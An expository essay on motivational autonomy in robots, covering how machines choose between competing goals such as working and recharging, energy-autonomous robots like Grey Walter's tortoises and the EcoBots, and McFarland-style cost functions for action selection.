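# Motivational autonomy in robots: choosing between competing goals, and what it would take for a machine to select its own aims

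## What it means for a robot to choose between goals

Motivational autonomy is a robot's ability to choose which of its goals to pursue now, based on its own state and evaluation. The choice arises for any machine that has several goals and cannot pursue them all at once, such as a robot that must both work and recharge. Biologists who study animal behaviour, roboticists, philosophers and designers of software agents have all written about this problem, but they do not all mean the same thing by autonomy.

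A robot that collects empty soda cans in an office building may run low on battery while cans still lie on the floor. It can keep collecting, or it can drive to the charging station and plug itself in. An operator with a remote control might make that choice. A programmer might have made it months earlier, by writing a line of code that sends the robot to the charger at 20 per cent. Or the robot's own software might make it on the spot, by predicting the likely result of each option from the distance to the charger, the remaining charge and the rate at which people are dropping cans. The robot's behaviour might look the same to an observer in all three cases.

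The can collector comes from a textbook chapter by Pfeifer and Scheier, *Embodied Cognitive Science*. They point out that both working and charging carry risks. The robot loses energy while it works, even if its program doesn't register the loss, and cans keep piling up while it charges. If it charges for too long, there will be more cans than it could clear even in all its spare time. Self-sufficiency means keeping every vital resource within safe limits over the long run while still doing the work. Energy autonomy is the narrower ability to obtain the energy it needs without human help, and a robot may have it and still fail to clear the cans.

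In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2011) says that goals can conflict because they logically contradict each other or because they compete for a limited resource, such as time or effort. Charging and collecting conflict only over resources, since the robot could do both with a larger battery or a longer day. The better choice depends on the charge, the distance and the amount of mess, so no fixed ranking of the two goals is always right.

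### What counts as a goal

A program needs a more exact definition of a goal than everyday speech provides. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) define goals in terms of the states a system could be in. A goal is a pair, G = {s, F}, where s is the current state and F is a set of final states that does not include s. The system works to get from s into F, and the goal ends when it arrives. Two goals are equivalent if they have the same final states. For the can collector, F might contain every state in which no can lies on the floor.

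This definition fits the cans well but not the battery, because a robot with a healthy battery is already in one of the states it needs to be in and has to stay there. Covrigaru and Lindsay acknowledge that their definition excludes such goals and that the omission is important. For robots, it helps to define a goal more broadly, as a state or range of states that a system works to reach or keep.

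Goals can also be final or instrumental. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Recharging seems instrumental, since the robot charges so that it can keep collecting cans. Covrigaru and Lindsay do not count subgoals towards autonomy, because problem-solving programs routinely derive them from the goals above them. In their view, an autonomous system needs more than one independent goal at the top level. A chess computer cannot choose between goals because it can only play chess. If charging is just a step towards more cans, the can collector cannot choose between goals either, and its trips to the charger are planning, much like giving up a pawn for a better position.

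The psychologist Masanao Toda imagined the pure case in 1961. His "Fungus Eater" story, retold by Pfeifer and Scheier, describes a robot on a distant planet that is rewarded only for the uranium ore it collects. It runs on a local fungus, every activity including thinking uses fuel, and it dies when the fuel runs out. Fungus is useful only as fuel for mining. Still, the robot is too far away for remote control, so it must decide for itself, hour by hour, whether to look for ore or fungus. A designer can also make the charge level a top-level goal by penalising a low battery however the work is going. It therefore seems better to count choices between instrumental goals as motivational autonomy too, and to examine what determines them. Covrigaru and Lindsay's stricter condition is still relevant to the separate question of whether the machine has anything to pursue besides its one job.

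In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), David McFarland, a British biologist who also worked on robots, classifies systems by the role a goal plays in them. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour, for instance by stopping, once it reaches a certain state. A goal-seeking system moves towards a goal that it does not represent internally, according to the blog review *Guilty Robots*, which quotes the book briefly. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), another reader's summary, gives an example of each: a doorbell buzzer is goal-achieving, a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl is goal-seeking, and a thermostat is goal-directed.

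One robot's charging behaviour can involve all three. A charger that cuts the current when the battery is full is goal-achieving. A robot whose light sensors drive its wheels, so that it always turns towards the lamp above the charging station, is goal-seeking. A robot whose software stores a target charge and acts on the difference between that target and the present reading is goal-directed.

None of this amounts to choosing between goals. The thermostat is goal-directed but has only one goal. An engineer could build a robot that steers by two lamps, one over the charger and one over the work area, with the battery voltage setting how strongly each lamp pulls. That robot would switch between charging and working without representing either. McFarland himself doubted how useful the notion of a represented goal is. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists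 and three philosophers, he questioned whether the study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directedness, while the philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without it.

### McFarland on motivation

In 1991, McFarland defined motivation in an automaton, whether animal or machine, as the part of its total state that determines its behaviour. The can collector's motivational state would include the battery reading and the position of the nearest can, but not the colour of the casing. By this definition, every robot that does anything has a motivational state, including those with the most rigid behaviour.

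An autonomous agent's motivational state also includes a cognitive evaluation of the likely consequences of its possible next actions, and McFarland adds that such an evaluation implies optimisation by some criterion. For the can collector, this means the software predicts how each option (charging now or collecting for ten more minutes) would leave the robot and the floor, scores that state, and starts on the option with the best score. The score has to put charge and cans on one scale. A crude version would weigh the deficit, the gap between the present charge and the ideal one, against how easily the robot can reach the charger.

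In the later book, McFarland reserves "cognitive" for processes that manipulate explicit representations. On that reading, the older definition is quite demanding, because the agent must contain explicit representations of outcomes that have not happened yet.

In an extract from the book on OUPblog, the publisher's website, McFarland illustrates the missing ingredient with an imaginary robot sheepdog whose overriding priority is to keep the flock together. A "type-I" robot does this skilfully. It slows down for the slowest animal, because pushing too hard would break up the flock, but moves fast enough to stop the sheep wandering off in a new direction. One day a sheep is lame, and the shepherd orders the robot to go faster because he wants to leave that sheep behind. A type-I robot would speed up a little and then drop back, because it can't do anything else. The robot in the story does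 this at first, but then suddenly accelerates, leaves the lame sheep and rounds up the rest. It turns out to be a "type-II" robot, which the designer describes as the same but a bit more intelligent.

McFarland tells the story to ask whether the second robot understood what the shepherd wanted. The type-I robot is more instructive about motivational autonomy. It constantly adjusts its speed, but nothing it could foresee would change the order of its priorities, so there is nothing to decide by evaluation. The type-II robot's behaviour proves less than it seems to, because a programmer could get the same result with a rule to abandon the slowest animal after the third order to hurry.

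McFarland's discussion of animals raises the same difficulty. He contrasts two accounts of how a creature settles competing demands. On the hedonic account, it combines the pleasure and displeasure that arise from various parts of its body, and acts to maximise the pleasure and minimise the displeasure. On the automaton account, it adjusts automatically and still reaches the best available compromise. Both creatures maximise something, but the quantity is explicit only on the hedonic account. Good compromises therefore don't prove that anything inside the creature compares outcomes, though with a robot we can at least read the program to look for such a comparison.

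McFarland's main worked example, a robot night watchman, starts out simpler than the sheepdog. The robot has to spot intruders, call for help when necessary, and save enough energy to work again the next day. It cannot treat every noise as an emergency, because each trip to the fence drains its battery. McFarland places the robot in a market economy, where nobody would buy it unless it paid for itself, and he thinks natural selection similarly favours animals that use their resources economically. Times Higher Education's review of *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008) describes his approach as a hybrid of behaviourism and economics, in which costs and benefits explain how a successful robot or animal balances its decisions.

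Over the course of the book, McFarland builds on this basic robot, aiming for one that people could hold accountable for what it does. Such a robot would need values of its own and not just its designer's, although he thinks it could learn values only if some others stayed fixed. This goes beyond motivational autonomy to self-direction, the ability to set or revise one's own ends as well as choose among given ones. Mental abilities are a separate subject, which McFarland leaves to his last numbered chapter, "Mental autonomy", according to the contents list at the bookseller NHBS.

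### Whose goals, and how much supervision

Writing about software agents in 1995, Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, which he also calls goal autonomy. A drone that works out its own route to a destination chosen by its operator has executive autonomy, because it chooses only the means. In motivational autonomy, which he considers the deeper form, the agent has goals of its own. He also insists that autonomy is a relation. An agent is autonomous from something or someone, with regard to a particular goal and in a particular context, so it may be autonomous from its surroundings but not from its owner.

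On this account, an agent can have its own goals and still take on other people's. Castelfranchi writes that goals may come from evolution or a designer, from the agent's own learning or reasoning, or from other people, whose goals it may adopt in response to an order, a norm or a request. An agent adopts a goal when it takes it on because it believes someone else has it, and for some motive of its own. Suppose the office manager tells the can collector to do the fourth floor first. If the order overwrites the robot's task list, the robot has not adopted the goal. The robot keeps its autonomy, even when it obeys, if the order is added as one more candidate goal that the software can reject when the battery would not last.

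In *Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno interpret Castelfranchi as saying that autonomy requires the ability to generate goals, select among them and decide when to adopt other agents' goals. Their own theory emphasizes generation. They propose that autonomous agents generate goals from motivations, which are standing desires or preferences. In their example, greed is a motivation that doesn't specify a state of affairs but may give rise to a goal that does, such as robbing a bank. They need motivations as a starting point because, if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end.

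Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that a system can be autonomous without generating new goals. If it can choose between watching television at home and going to the cinema, it makes an autonomous decision, in their view, even if it already had both goals. Their position is the stronger one for the low-battery problem, because the need for charge is built in on any account and the interesting differences between robots lie in how they act on it. Luck and d'Inverno's condition matters more when the question is where a machine's goals come from. The two views are compatible if we use different terms for choosing between existing goals and generating new ones.

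Predictability is a separate matter from autonomy. Covrigaru and Lindsay assume that dogs and chess computers are equally deterministic, so unpredictability cannot be what makes the dog autonomous. Pfeifer and Scheier instead tie an agent's autonomy to how little others know about its internal state, because someone who knew that state and the laws by which it changes could steer the agent at will. That seems right about control by outsiders, but even if an engineer could forecast every choice a robot makes, those choices would still result from the robot's own evaluation.

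In human-robot interaction research, autonomy usually has a plainer meaning, which is how little a human operator intervenes while the robot runs. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers from four leading venues in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. In 238 papers, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of these, about three quarters, concerned operator intervention, which Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy. The online reference text *Autonomy* describes a similar measure, "neglect tolerance", which is how long people can leave a robot alone.

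Kim and colleagues have a category closer to motivational autonomy, called "intentional autonomy", which is the degree of the robot's own goal-oriented involvement while it runs. They found it in three papers. They also treat the robot's involvement and the operator's as independent quantities, whereas in many older models 90 per cent human involvement leaves 10 per cent for the robot. A drone swarm, for example, can have a lot of both. By the same reasoning, an operator's absence does not in itself give the robot anything to choose.

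### Four machines

The definitions come apart most clearly on particular machines. The verdicts below depend on details that the text after the table fills in.

| Machine | Energy autonomy | Motivational autonomy | Operational autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote-controlled robot that feeds itself | Yes | No | Low |
| Mains-powered arm that picks its next job | No | Yes, if it weighs the options | High |
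| Vacuum cleaner that docks at a fixed charge | Modest | Very little | High |
| McFarland's night watchman | Yes, given a charger it can reach | Yes | High |

Suppose the remote-controlled robot carries microbial fuel cells, which turn organic matter into electricity, and takes in fuel from whatever ground it crosses as an operator steers it. Nobody ever charges it, so it has energy autonomy. But it has no motivational autonomy, because even if it is about to run out of fuel on bare concrete, it will stay there until the operator moves it. If the operator had to look for ground rich in organic matter and drive the robot there, however, a person would be doing the foraging, and even the energy autonomy would be in doubt.

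The arm is the opposite case. It draws its power through a cable, which is Pfeifer and Scheier's own example of a robot that is not self-sufficient. Suppose it has parts to sort, parts to polish and a joint that is running hot. If its software predicts how each job would affect the joint and the backlog, then starts the job with the best predicted result, the arm has motivational autonomy even though it depends on people for all its power. It has none if it takes the next item from a foreman's list. Covrigaru and Lindsay make a similar point about UNIX, which acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a process but which most people would not call autonomous. They also observe that human infants need constant help to stay alive yet are generally regarded as autonomous, "especially by their parents", so dependence by itself does not count against the arm.

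The vacuum cleaner is the hardest to classify. It finds its own way to the dock, but people keep the dock supplied with current, so its energy autonomy is limited. Its operational autonomy is high, and Kim and colleagues use a Roomba to illustrate a robot that needs no one while it works. Its internal state also determines when it stops cleaning, since the battery reading is part of its motivational state. But it doesn't evaluate whether to clean or recharge. It follows a battery threshold that an engineer chose once, for an average home. If the threshold is 20 per cent, the robot stops at that level even when it is right beside the dock with only a metre left to clean, and carries on at 21 per cent even when it is at the far end of a long corridor and will run flat on the way back.

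A well-chosen threshold is arguably an implicit evaluation, like the compromise in McFarland's automaton. It might work as well as any forecast in a home where nothing ever changed. But when conditions vary, a robot that compares outcomes will leave the corridor early and finish the room beside the dock, while the threshold robot will do neither unless someone adds more rules. With enough rules, the two robots would be hard to tell apart by their behaviour, which is a good reason to treat motivational autonomy as a matter of degree, though a vacuum cleaner with only a single threshold still does not count as choosing between goals.

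The night-watchman robot has both abilities, provided it can reach a charging point without help. Suppose it is three in the morning, the battery is at 30 per cent, something moves by the far fence and the charger is in the other direction. The robot can go and look, call for help and stay put, or charge first and risk missing an intruder. With no one there to ask, it has to weigh how much charge the trip to the fence would use, how much loss an undetected burglary would cause and how many hours remain until dawn. But it cannot conclude that guarding warehouses is not worth doing. Its designer gave it the goals it chooses among, so it has motivational autonomy without self-direction.

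Energy autonomy and motivational autonomy can thus each occur without the other, but within a single robot they may affect each other. In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010) observed that existing research had concentrated on one or the other, and they simulated a robot that combined the two. The robot ran on an artificial metabolism and had to manage two resources. Artificial evolution shaped its behaviour, and states resembling motivation emerged. When the experimenters then altered the metabolism, the robot became worse at anticipating, even when its energy constraints were much looser than those it had evolved under. This suggests that the way a robot gets its power can shape the way it chooses, though one simulated robot is thin evidence for a general rule.

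## Robots that supply their own power

In 1948 and 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter, who worked in Bristol, built two small robots that could recharge themselves. He called them tortoises, because of their domed shells, and named them Elmer and Elsie. Each had a light sensor, a touch contact, two motors and a control circuit with two vacuum tubes. A tortoise steered towards moderate light and turned away from very bright light. Walter put a charger and a bright lamp inside a hutch. With a full battery, a tortoise would head for the hutch from a distance and veer off once the light became too strong. As the battery ran down, the amplifier behind the light sensor lost sensitivity, so the lamp stopped repelling the tortoise, which then drove all the way in. Contacts in the hutch completed a charging circuit, and the motors stayed off until the battery recovered.

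No part of Walter's tortoise compared charging with exploring. The battery voltage was part of its motivational state, since it changed how the lamp affected the steering, but Walter had fixed that effect when he chose the lamp and the amplifier. The tortoise's energy autonomy was partial too, because it depended on a hutch that Walter had built and connected to the mains.

Later engineers made the trip to the charger more reliable. The Johns Hopkins Beast, a robot from the early 1960s, felt its way along corridor walls until it found a socket and plugged itself in. Robot vacuum cleaners usually follow an infrared signal to their dock. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, that walks to a rack and replaces the spent battery in its back with a charged one, which the company says takes about three minutes. Press accounts of the launch said the robot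 can choose between swapping and charging based on how urgent its work is. If so, its software chooses between two ways of refuelling, but a promotional video cannot establish whether it also weighs refuelling against the work itself.

All these machines need someone to keep the socket live or the rack full. In *Artificial Metabolism*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman argue that such a robot is autonomous in its control decisions but not in its energy, because it could not replenish itself without people. Solar panels remove that dependence. In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) cite NASA's Mars rover Spirit as a robot that already sustained itself. Spirit had energy autonomy but little motivational autonomy, since a team on Earth planned most of its working days. But sunlight doesn't reach sewers or deep water, and the Bristol group wanted robots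 that could run on food.

### Electricity from food

The group's first attempt, Slugbot, was supposed to catch slugs and ferment them into methane for a fuel cell. Ieropoulos and Zertuche Moreno report in *Microbial Fuel Cells powering robots and beyond; historical perspective and future directions* that it could find and pick up slugs, but the team soon realised that the methane stage was infeasible. John Greenman, a microbiologist in the group, suggested microbial fuel cells instead, which led to the EcoBot series.

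A microbial fuel cell has two chambers with a membrane between them. Bacteria in one chamber break down food and release electrons, which reach an electrode either through a chemical that carries them out of the bacteria or, in some species, by direct contact. The electrons power the robot as they flow through an external circuit to an electrode in the other chamber, while hydrogen ions cross the membrane. At the second electrode, the electrons and ions combine with oxygen to form water, or a chemical such as ferricyanide takes up the electrons.

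EcoBot-I's eight cells, which contained *E. coli* and sugar, produced too little current to drive a motor directly, so they charged a bank of six capacitors. When the stored energy reached an upper threshold, the circuit released it to the motors, and two light sensors steered the robot towards a lamp. When the energy fell to a lower threshold, the robot stopped while the capacitors recharged. Its makers call this "pulsed behaviour". EcoBot-I used ferricyanide, which runs out, and The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports that the robot eventually poisoned itself with its own by-products.

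EcoBot-II replaced the *E. coli* with mixed bacteria from sewage sludge and took its oxygen from the air. It weighed 780 grams, including its eight cells, and worked in bursts, each time moving, measuring the temperature and sending the reading by radio. Melhuish and colleagues fed it sugar, rotten peach or dead flies. It took about 15 hours to cover 50 centimetres on sugar, under 8 on peach and just over 6 on flies. Each cell delivered about 20 microwatts on average, so the eight together gave roughly 160, about a hundredth of what an ordinary indicator light needs.

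In the endurance tests, the researchers put one fly in each cell and let the robot run until it stopped, which took 11 days on average. It covered an average of 2 metres. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, gives the best run as 12 days and 2.15 metres. The 2006 paper reports 150 moves in 264 hours for the long runs, or one move every hour and three quarters. It also says the robot moved about 2 centimetres every 14 minutes for 12 days, but at that rate it would have covered more than 20 metres. The 14-minute cycle comes from the short runs, when the food was fresh.

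The eight flies together contained about 701 joules, and over the long run the robot got 9.5 joules of useful output from them, an efficiency of 1.35 per cent. Those 9.5 joules are about enough to lift a one-kilogram bag of sugar by a metre. Each burst used about 0.06 joules.

EcoBot-II got its electricity from food, but it couldn't catch its own flies or get rid of its waste. People moistened its electrodes with artificial seawater once a day for about the first five days and topped up the cells with rainwater.

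EcoBot-III, from 2010, came closer to full energy autonomy. It had 48 much smaller cells in two tiers, an artificial stomach and a pump that expelled undigested waste every 24 hours. Its designers meant it to run either on flies, which it would attract with pheromones and ultraviolet light, or on liquid food such as partly treated sewage. They tested it in a heated enclosure, where it moved along a steel track between wastewater, which fed the bacteria, and tap water, which kept the electrodes wet. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that it ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure. According to The Engineer, the part that failed was a pump. During that week, the robot's only work was collecting the food and water it needed to keep running.

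Later robots of this kind operate in water. Row-bot, an artificial water boatman described in *Row-bot* (Ieropoulos, 2015), paddles across a pond and takes in liquid through a mouth that also pushes spent liquid out of its microbial stomach. *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) presents a soft mouth that makes it possible to connect several such stomachs in series underwater, which had been difficult.

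*Robot Metabolism*, a 2025 paper from Columbia University, uses "metabolism" to mean taking in parts rather than fuel. Philippe Wyder and colleagues built bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends by magnets. The modules linked up into flat shapes and then into a tetrahedron, and a tetrahedron that picked up one more bar as a walking stick moved downhill about two thirds faster. The work is relevant to growth and repair, which a robot would need to last for years without people, but it doesn't solve the energy problem. A robot can also pick up a spare part without weighing it against any other goal.

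### Does a robot have to feed itself to make its own choices?

Several researchers hold that a robot must manage its own energy to be truly autonomous. Ieropoulos told The Engineer that making decisions in a changing environment isn't enough unless the robot also takes account of how it collects, distributes and manages energy. *AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 position paper, goes further, arguing that living things must keep acting to stay viable, whereas current AI systems optimise objectives that people specify and have no internal pressure to persist. It concludes that artificial general intelligence will need "artificial hunger", an internal energetic imperative, before it can have real agency, self-directed learning or consciousness.

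A robot can get its energy from food without choosing between goals. EcoBot-II ran on flies but made no choices. Two voltage thresholds determined when it moved, and its light sensors determined where. According to Ieropoulos and colleagues, the first two EcoBots only accumulated energy between bursts of activity. EcoBot-III collected its own food and water, but it had no other task that competed with collecting them.

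It is harder to judge whether a robot must supply its own power for its choices to count as its own. Two delivery robots might run the same software, which predicts the result of each possible action and picks the best. One finds its own fuel, while a technician changes the other's battery whenever it returns to the depot. If both have the same charge left, the same parcels to deliver and the same distance to their next supply, the software makes the same comparison and the same choice in both. It is hard to see why only the first robot's choice should count as its own.

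The technician could withhold the battery and so has power over the second robot. On Castelfranchi's relational account, the robot is therefore not autonomous from the technician where energy is concerned. But the infants that Covrigaru and Lindsay mention are dependent in the same way, and dependence limits the options without determining which one is chosen. A defender of *AGI Needs Hunger* could reply that only a body that maintains itself has anything at stake in the outcome. That may be so, but it is a claim about what makes a goal one's own, and finding fuel is at most one part of maintaining such a body.

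A better argument for taking energy seriously is that a robot with unlimited power never has to stop work to refuel. But this argument depends on whether energy is scarce, regardless of who provides it. A robot that feeds itself in a pond full of food may never face the conflict, while one that relies on a technician for power and works long shifts faces it every day.

### What scarcity adds and what it leaves out

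Melhuish and colleagues define energetic autonomy as the ability to stay viable for long periods without an irrecoverable deficit in any vital resource. This is broader than obtaining energy and closer to self-sufficiency. It also requires the robot to keep its internal variables within lethal limits, beyond which it stops functioning. EcoBot-II's energy supply is so small that nearly everything it does brings it closer to one of these limits.

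This changes the options a controller has to consider. Doing nothing becomes useful, because a robot that waits can later do something that takes more energy. But while it waits, the robot must keep its temperature and acidity within bounds, and it passes up whatever else it could have done. It may also need to interrupt its mission when it comes across a fallen apple. Deliberation uses energy too, and Melhuish and colleagues expect monitoring and planning to use more of it as such robots become more sophisticated. In *Artificial Metabolism*, Ieropoulos and colleagues had already concluded that a simple low-battery warning would not be enough for a robot that has to find its own raw food.

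A small energy budget can force a robot to choose between goals without determining which choice is best. Suppose a robot like EcoBot-II could spend each burst of energy either moving or sending a temperature reading. It has enough energy for 100 bursts, and its next meal is 40 moves away. It can send 60 readings and then set off, set off at once and send readings along the way, or send none and arrive with energy to spare. All three plans keep it running. The budget rules out a sixty-first reading before the meal, but the choice among the remaining plans depends on how much a reading is worth, how much worse a late reading is than an early one, and how much risk of missing the meal is acceptable.

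Lowe and colleagues used artificial evolution to produce the rule in their simulation. The simulated robot moved around a three-dimensional world and had a batch of microbial fuel cells as its metabolism. Its controller was a variant of a GasNet, a neural network whose units can affect one another through a simulated gas as well as through ordinary connections. The researchers joined this network to a vision system, so that what the robot saw and the state of its fuel cells together shaped its movements. Two workable strategies evolved, each with its own regular rhythm, and the motivation-like states were phases of those rhythms.

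In a companion study by Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues (2010), *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*, a simulated robot with such a metabolism had to keep both the water at one electrode and the food energy at the other at workable levels. After evolution, these two quantities modulated the robot's behaviour without a separate module to select actions. Montebelli and colleagues also compared robots that moved continuously with robots that moved in pulses, and found that both strategies could keep a robot running.

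Lowe and colleagues take their results to support the hypothesis that grounding motivation in a metabolism is critical to adaptivity and cognition. Their main evidence is that the robots stopped anticipating when the metabolism was altered. But evolution had tuned the controllers to one metabolism, and a controller tuned to one set of conditions will often do worse under another. A robot that evolved with an ordinary battery might also anticipate badly after someone fitted a larger one. The experiment doesn't show that a robot without a metabolism cannot choose, but it does give a good reason to study energy and motivation together. A designer who develops the controller first and adds the power supply later may find that the timing no longer works.

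An evolved rule also reflects the fitness function, the score the experimenter uses to decide which controllers reproduce. McHale and Husbands gave a simulated robot the task of finding and collecting balls. They added energy constraints to the fitness function to influence how the robot carried out that task.

The 2025 preprint *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* separates needs from priorities more directly. Its artificial agent regulates its temperature as desert lizards do, by moving to warmer or cooler places, and balances this against energy, hydration, security and mating. The agent was more efficient and stable than a control agent that could not sense its own internal state. The researchers then made a "cautious" version that puts security ahead of everything else. Both versions have the same needs, but they act on them differently because of a ranking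 that the researchers wrote.

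## How a robot compares needs that have no common unit

The "cautious" agent put security first because its designers had ranked it first. A ranking gives the order of an agent's needs but not how much of one is worth how much of another, and many choices depend on those amounts. The can collector might have 40 watt-hours left in a 100-watt-hour battery, a motor at 60 degrees Celsius and nine cans on the floor. These readings have different units, so they can't be added or subtracted directly, but the robot can only drive in one direction at a time, so its software has to turn all three into one decision.

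Students of animal behaviour call this problem action selection. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, defines it as choosing, at each moment, the most appropriate action from a repertoire. His example is a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. It can graze, head for a water hole or stand still, but it can do only one at a time because these actions make incompatible demands on its body. Tyrrell also describes the problem as one of dividing time to satisfy many needs.

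### The state space

In 1981, McFarland and the biologist Alasdair Houston described an animal's condition as a point in a space. *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) explains this space and reviews the robot experiments that grew out of it. Each internal variable has its own axis, at right angles to the others, and every action moves the point. When the can collector works, the point moves towards less charge and fewer cans. When the robot charges, the point moves towards more charge and, if people are still dropping cans, more cans. The number of cans can have an axis because the robot keeps a count of them internally, even though the cans are outside it.

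The lethal limits form a boundary around this space, and Wawerla calls this boundary the lethal hull. An animal dies if it runs out of energy, or if its body becomes too hot or too cold for its chemistry to work. In the original account, the aim of action selection is to keep the point inside the boundary at all times.

Wawerla considers this aim too narrow for a robot with a job. A can-collecting robot could achieve it perfectly by never leaving its charger. He distinguishes essential resources, which an agent needs to keep functioning, from dispensable ones, such as mates or nesting material, which it can safely go without. Collected cans are dispensable, because the robot can keep running without them.

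The state space shows a designer how close the robot is to each limit and which way an action would move it. The designer also needs a cost function to rank two points that are both safely within the limits, such as a low battery with a clean floor and a full battery with a dirty one.

### From squared deficits to a product

In 1976, McFarland and the biologist Richard Sibly had already argued that the cost function should be convex, meaning that each further bit of a deficit raises the cost by more than the last. Losing ten watt-hours then matters much more when the battery is nearly empty than when it is full. Many functions have this property. Sibly and McFarland chose the square, according to Wawerla for purely mathematical reasons.

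The designer first puts each deficit on a scale from 0, the ideal value, to 1, the worst. The can collector has used 60 of its 100 watt-hours, so its energy deficit, E, is 0.6. If the designer treats 30 cans as the worst possible backlog, nine cans give a work deficit, W, of 0.3. Leaving out temperature for simplicity, the cost is

C = E² + W²

How fast charging reduces E depends on two things. One is the availability of energy, r, and the other is its accessibility, k, which limits how quickly the robot can take it in. While the robot charges, E falls at a rate of r × k. The slope of E² is 2E, so the cost falls 2E times as fast as E does. Charging therefore lowers the cost at a rate of 2E × r × k, using the values of r and k for energy, and working lowers it at a rate of 2W × r × k, using the values for work. The 2 appears on both sides and cancels out. The robot should charge if

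E × r(energy) × k(energy) > W × r(work) × k(work)

and work if the inequality goes the other way. The winning action is the one that lowers the cost fastest at that moment. A third need, such as cooling the motor, would add a third product to the comparison.

In 1996, Emmet Spier and McFarland pointed out that accessibility also depends on the tool, since soup is more accessible with a spoon than with chopsticks. Their simulated agent, which could use tools and followed the rule, did better than an agent that never used tools and one that always did. *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) merged availability and accessibility into a single cue. This made the rule simple enough for a small robot, which multiplies each deficit by its cue and acts on the larger product.

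Under McFarland's definition of motivation, the rule barely counts as evaluating consequences. It uses the cue in place of a prediction of how fast the deficit would shrink if the robot started reducing it now. Because it includes no later effects, it cannot find a plan that makes things worse for a few minutes but much better later.

### A worked example

Suppose the charger is far away, so the energy cue is 0.2, while the cans are close, with a cue of 0.5. With an energy deficit of 0.6 and a work deficit of 0.3, the energy product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the work product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The robot works, even though its energy deficit is twice its work deficit. If it then uses more charge while people drop cans as fast as it picks them up, only the energy product changes. When the energy deficit reaches 0.8, the energy product is 0.16 and the robot goes to recharge.

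The robot switches to charging at a deficit of 0.75, when a quarter of its charge is left. Unlike the vacuum cleaner's fixed threshold, this figure depends on how near the charger is. If the charger were nearby, with a cue of 0.5, the robot would go to it at a deficit of 0.3. It would therefore top up when it happened to be passing, and otherwise work for longer before recharging.

The energy cue also helps the robot finish what it starts, because the cue rises as the robot approaches the charger. If it reaches 0.9 at the dock, the energy product rises to 0.72, and the robot keeps charging until its deficit falls to about 0.17, assuming the work product is still 0.15. If the cue stayed at 0.2, the robot would turn back to the cans as soon as its deficit dropped below 0.75 again. The rule itself has no penalty for switching between activities.

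The choice of a squared cost affects these results. With the same deficits and cues, other powers give other decisions.

| Cost of each deficit | Energy score | Work score | Choice | Energy deficit at which the robot recharges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deficit itself | 0.2 | 0.5 | Work | Never, while there is work |
| Its square | 0.12 | 0.15 | Work | 0.75 |
| Its cube | 0.072 | 0.045 | Recharge | 0.47 |

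If cost equals the deficit, its slope is constant, so the size of the deficit doesn't affect the comparison. The robot then does whatever is easiest until there is none of it left to do. Cubing the deficit gives more weight to the larger one, so the robot leaves for the charger with over half its charge remaining. The argument for convexity rules out the first row but doesn't favor the second over the third.

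All three functions also treat an empty battery as just another bad state. If the backlog grows to 18 cans and the robot cannot keep up, the work deficit is 0.6 and the work product is 0.30. With the charger still far away, the energy product cannot exceed 0.20 even when the battery is flat, so the robot keeps working until it runs out of power. A designer could prevent this with an override, or with a penalty that rises without limit as the charge approaches zero. Either would have to take effect early enough for the robot to reach the charger.

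### When no charger is in sight

McFarland and Spier's real robots calculated each cue from the current sensor reading, so a robot that sensed no charging station had an energy cue of zero. In the example, the product of deficit and cue would then be zero whether the energy deficit was 0.8 or 0.99. The robot would never set off to look for a charger, because even one can in a distant corner would give a larger product.

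Spier's remedy was the "ambient cue", a minimum value that reflects the robot's trust that the resource exists somewhere in its world. The energy cue then never reaches zero. With an ambient cue of 0.2, an energy deficit of 0.8 again gives a product of 0.16, which exceeds the work product of 0.15, so the robot starts searching.

A cue above zero can still be too small. With an ambient cue of 0.05, the energy product is 0.04 at a deficit of 0.8 and only 0.05 with a flat battery, so the robot still works until its battery is flat unless the cans run out first. Where chargers are rare, the robot needs to leave earlier because it faces a longer search, but setting the ambient cue low to reflect that scarcity makes it leave later. The rule gives less weight to a resource that is hard to find. That makes sense for cans, which the robot can skip, but not for charge.

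### The Brussels arena

The robots came from an arena that McFarland had helped to design at the University of Brussels's artificial intelligence laboratory. He worked there with Luc Steels, the computer scientist who founded the laboratory. Steels recalls in Cabinet magazine that in the mid-1990s they decided to revive Grey Walter's tortoise experiments and to add competitors and the need to work.

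The arena had a charging station with a light on it and several boxes containing lamps. The station and the lamps shared a constant flow of energy, so every lit lamp left less for the robots. A robot could dim a lamp for a while by knocking against its box. *The origins of intelligence in artificial systems* (Steels, 1995) calls the lamps parasites that "regrow". When all the lamps were at full strength, the station did not have enough energy to recharge a robot. The experimenters deliberately made it impossible for one robot to survive alone.

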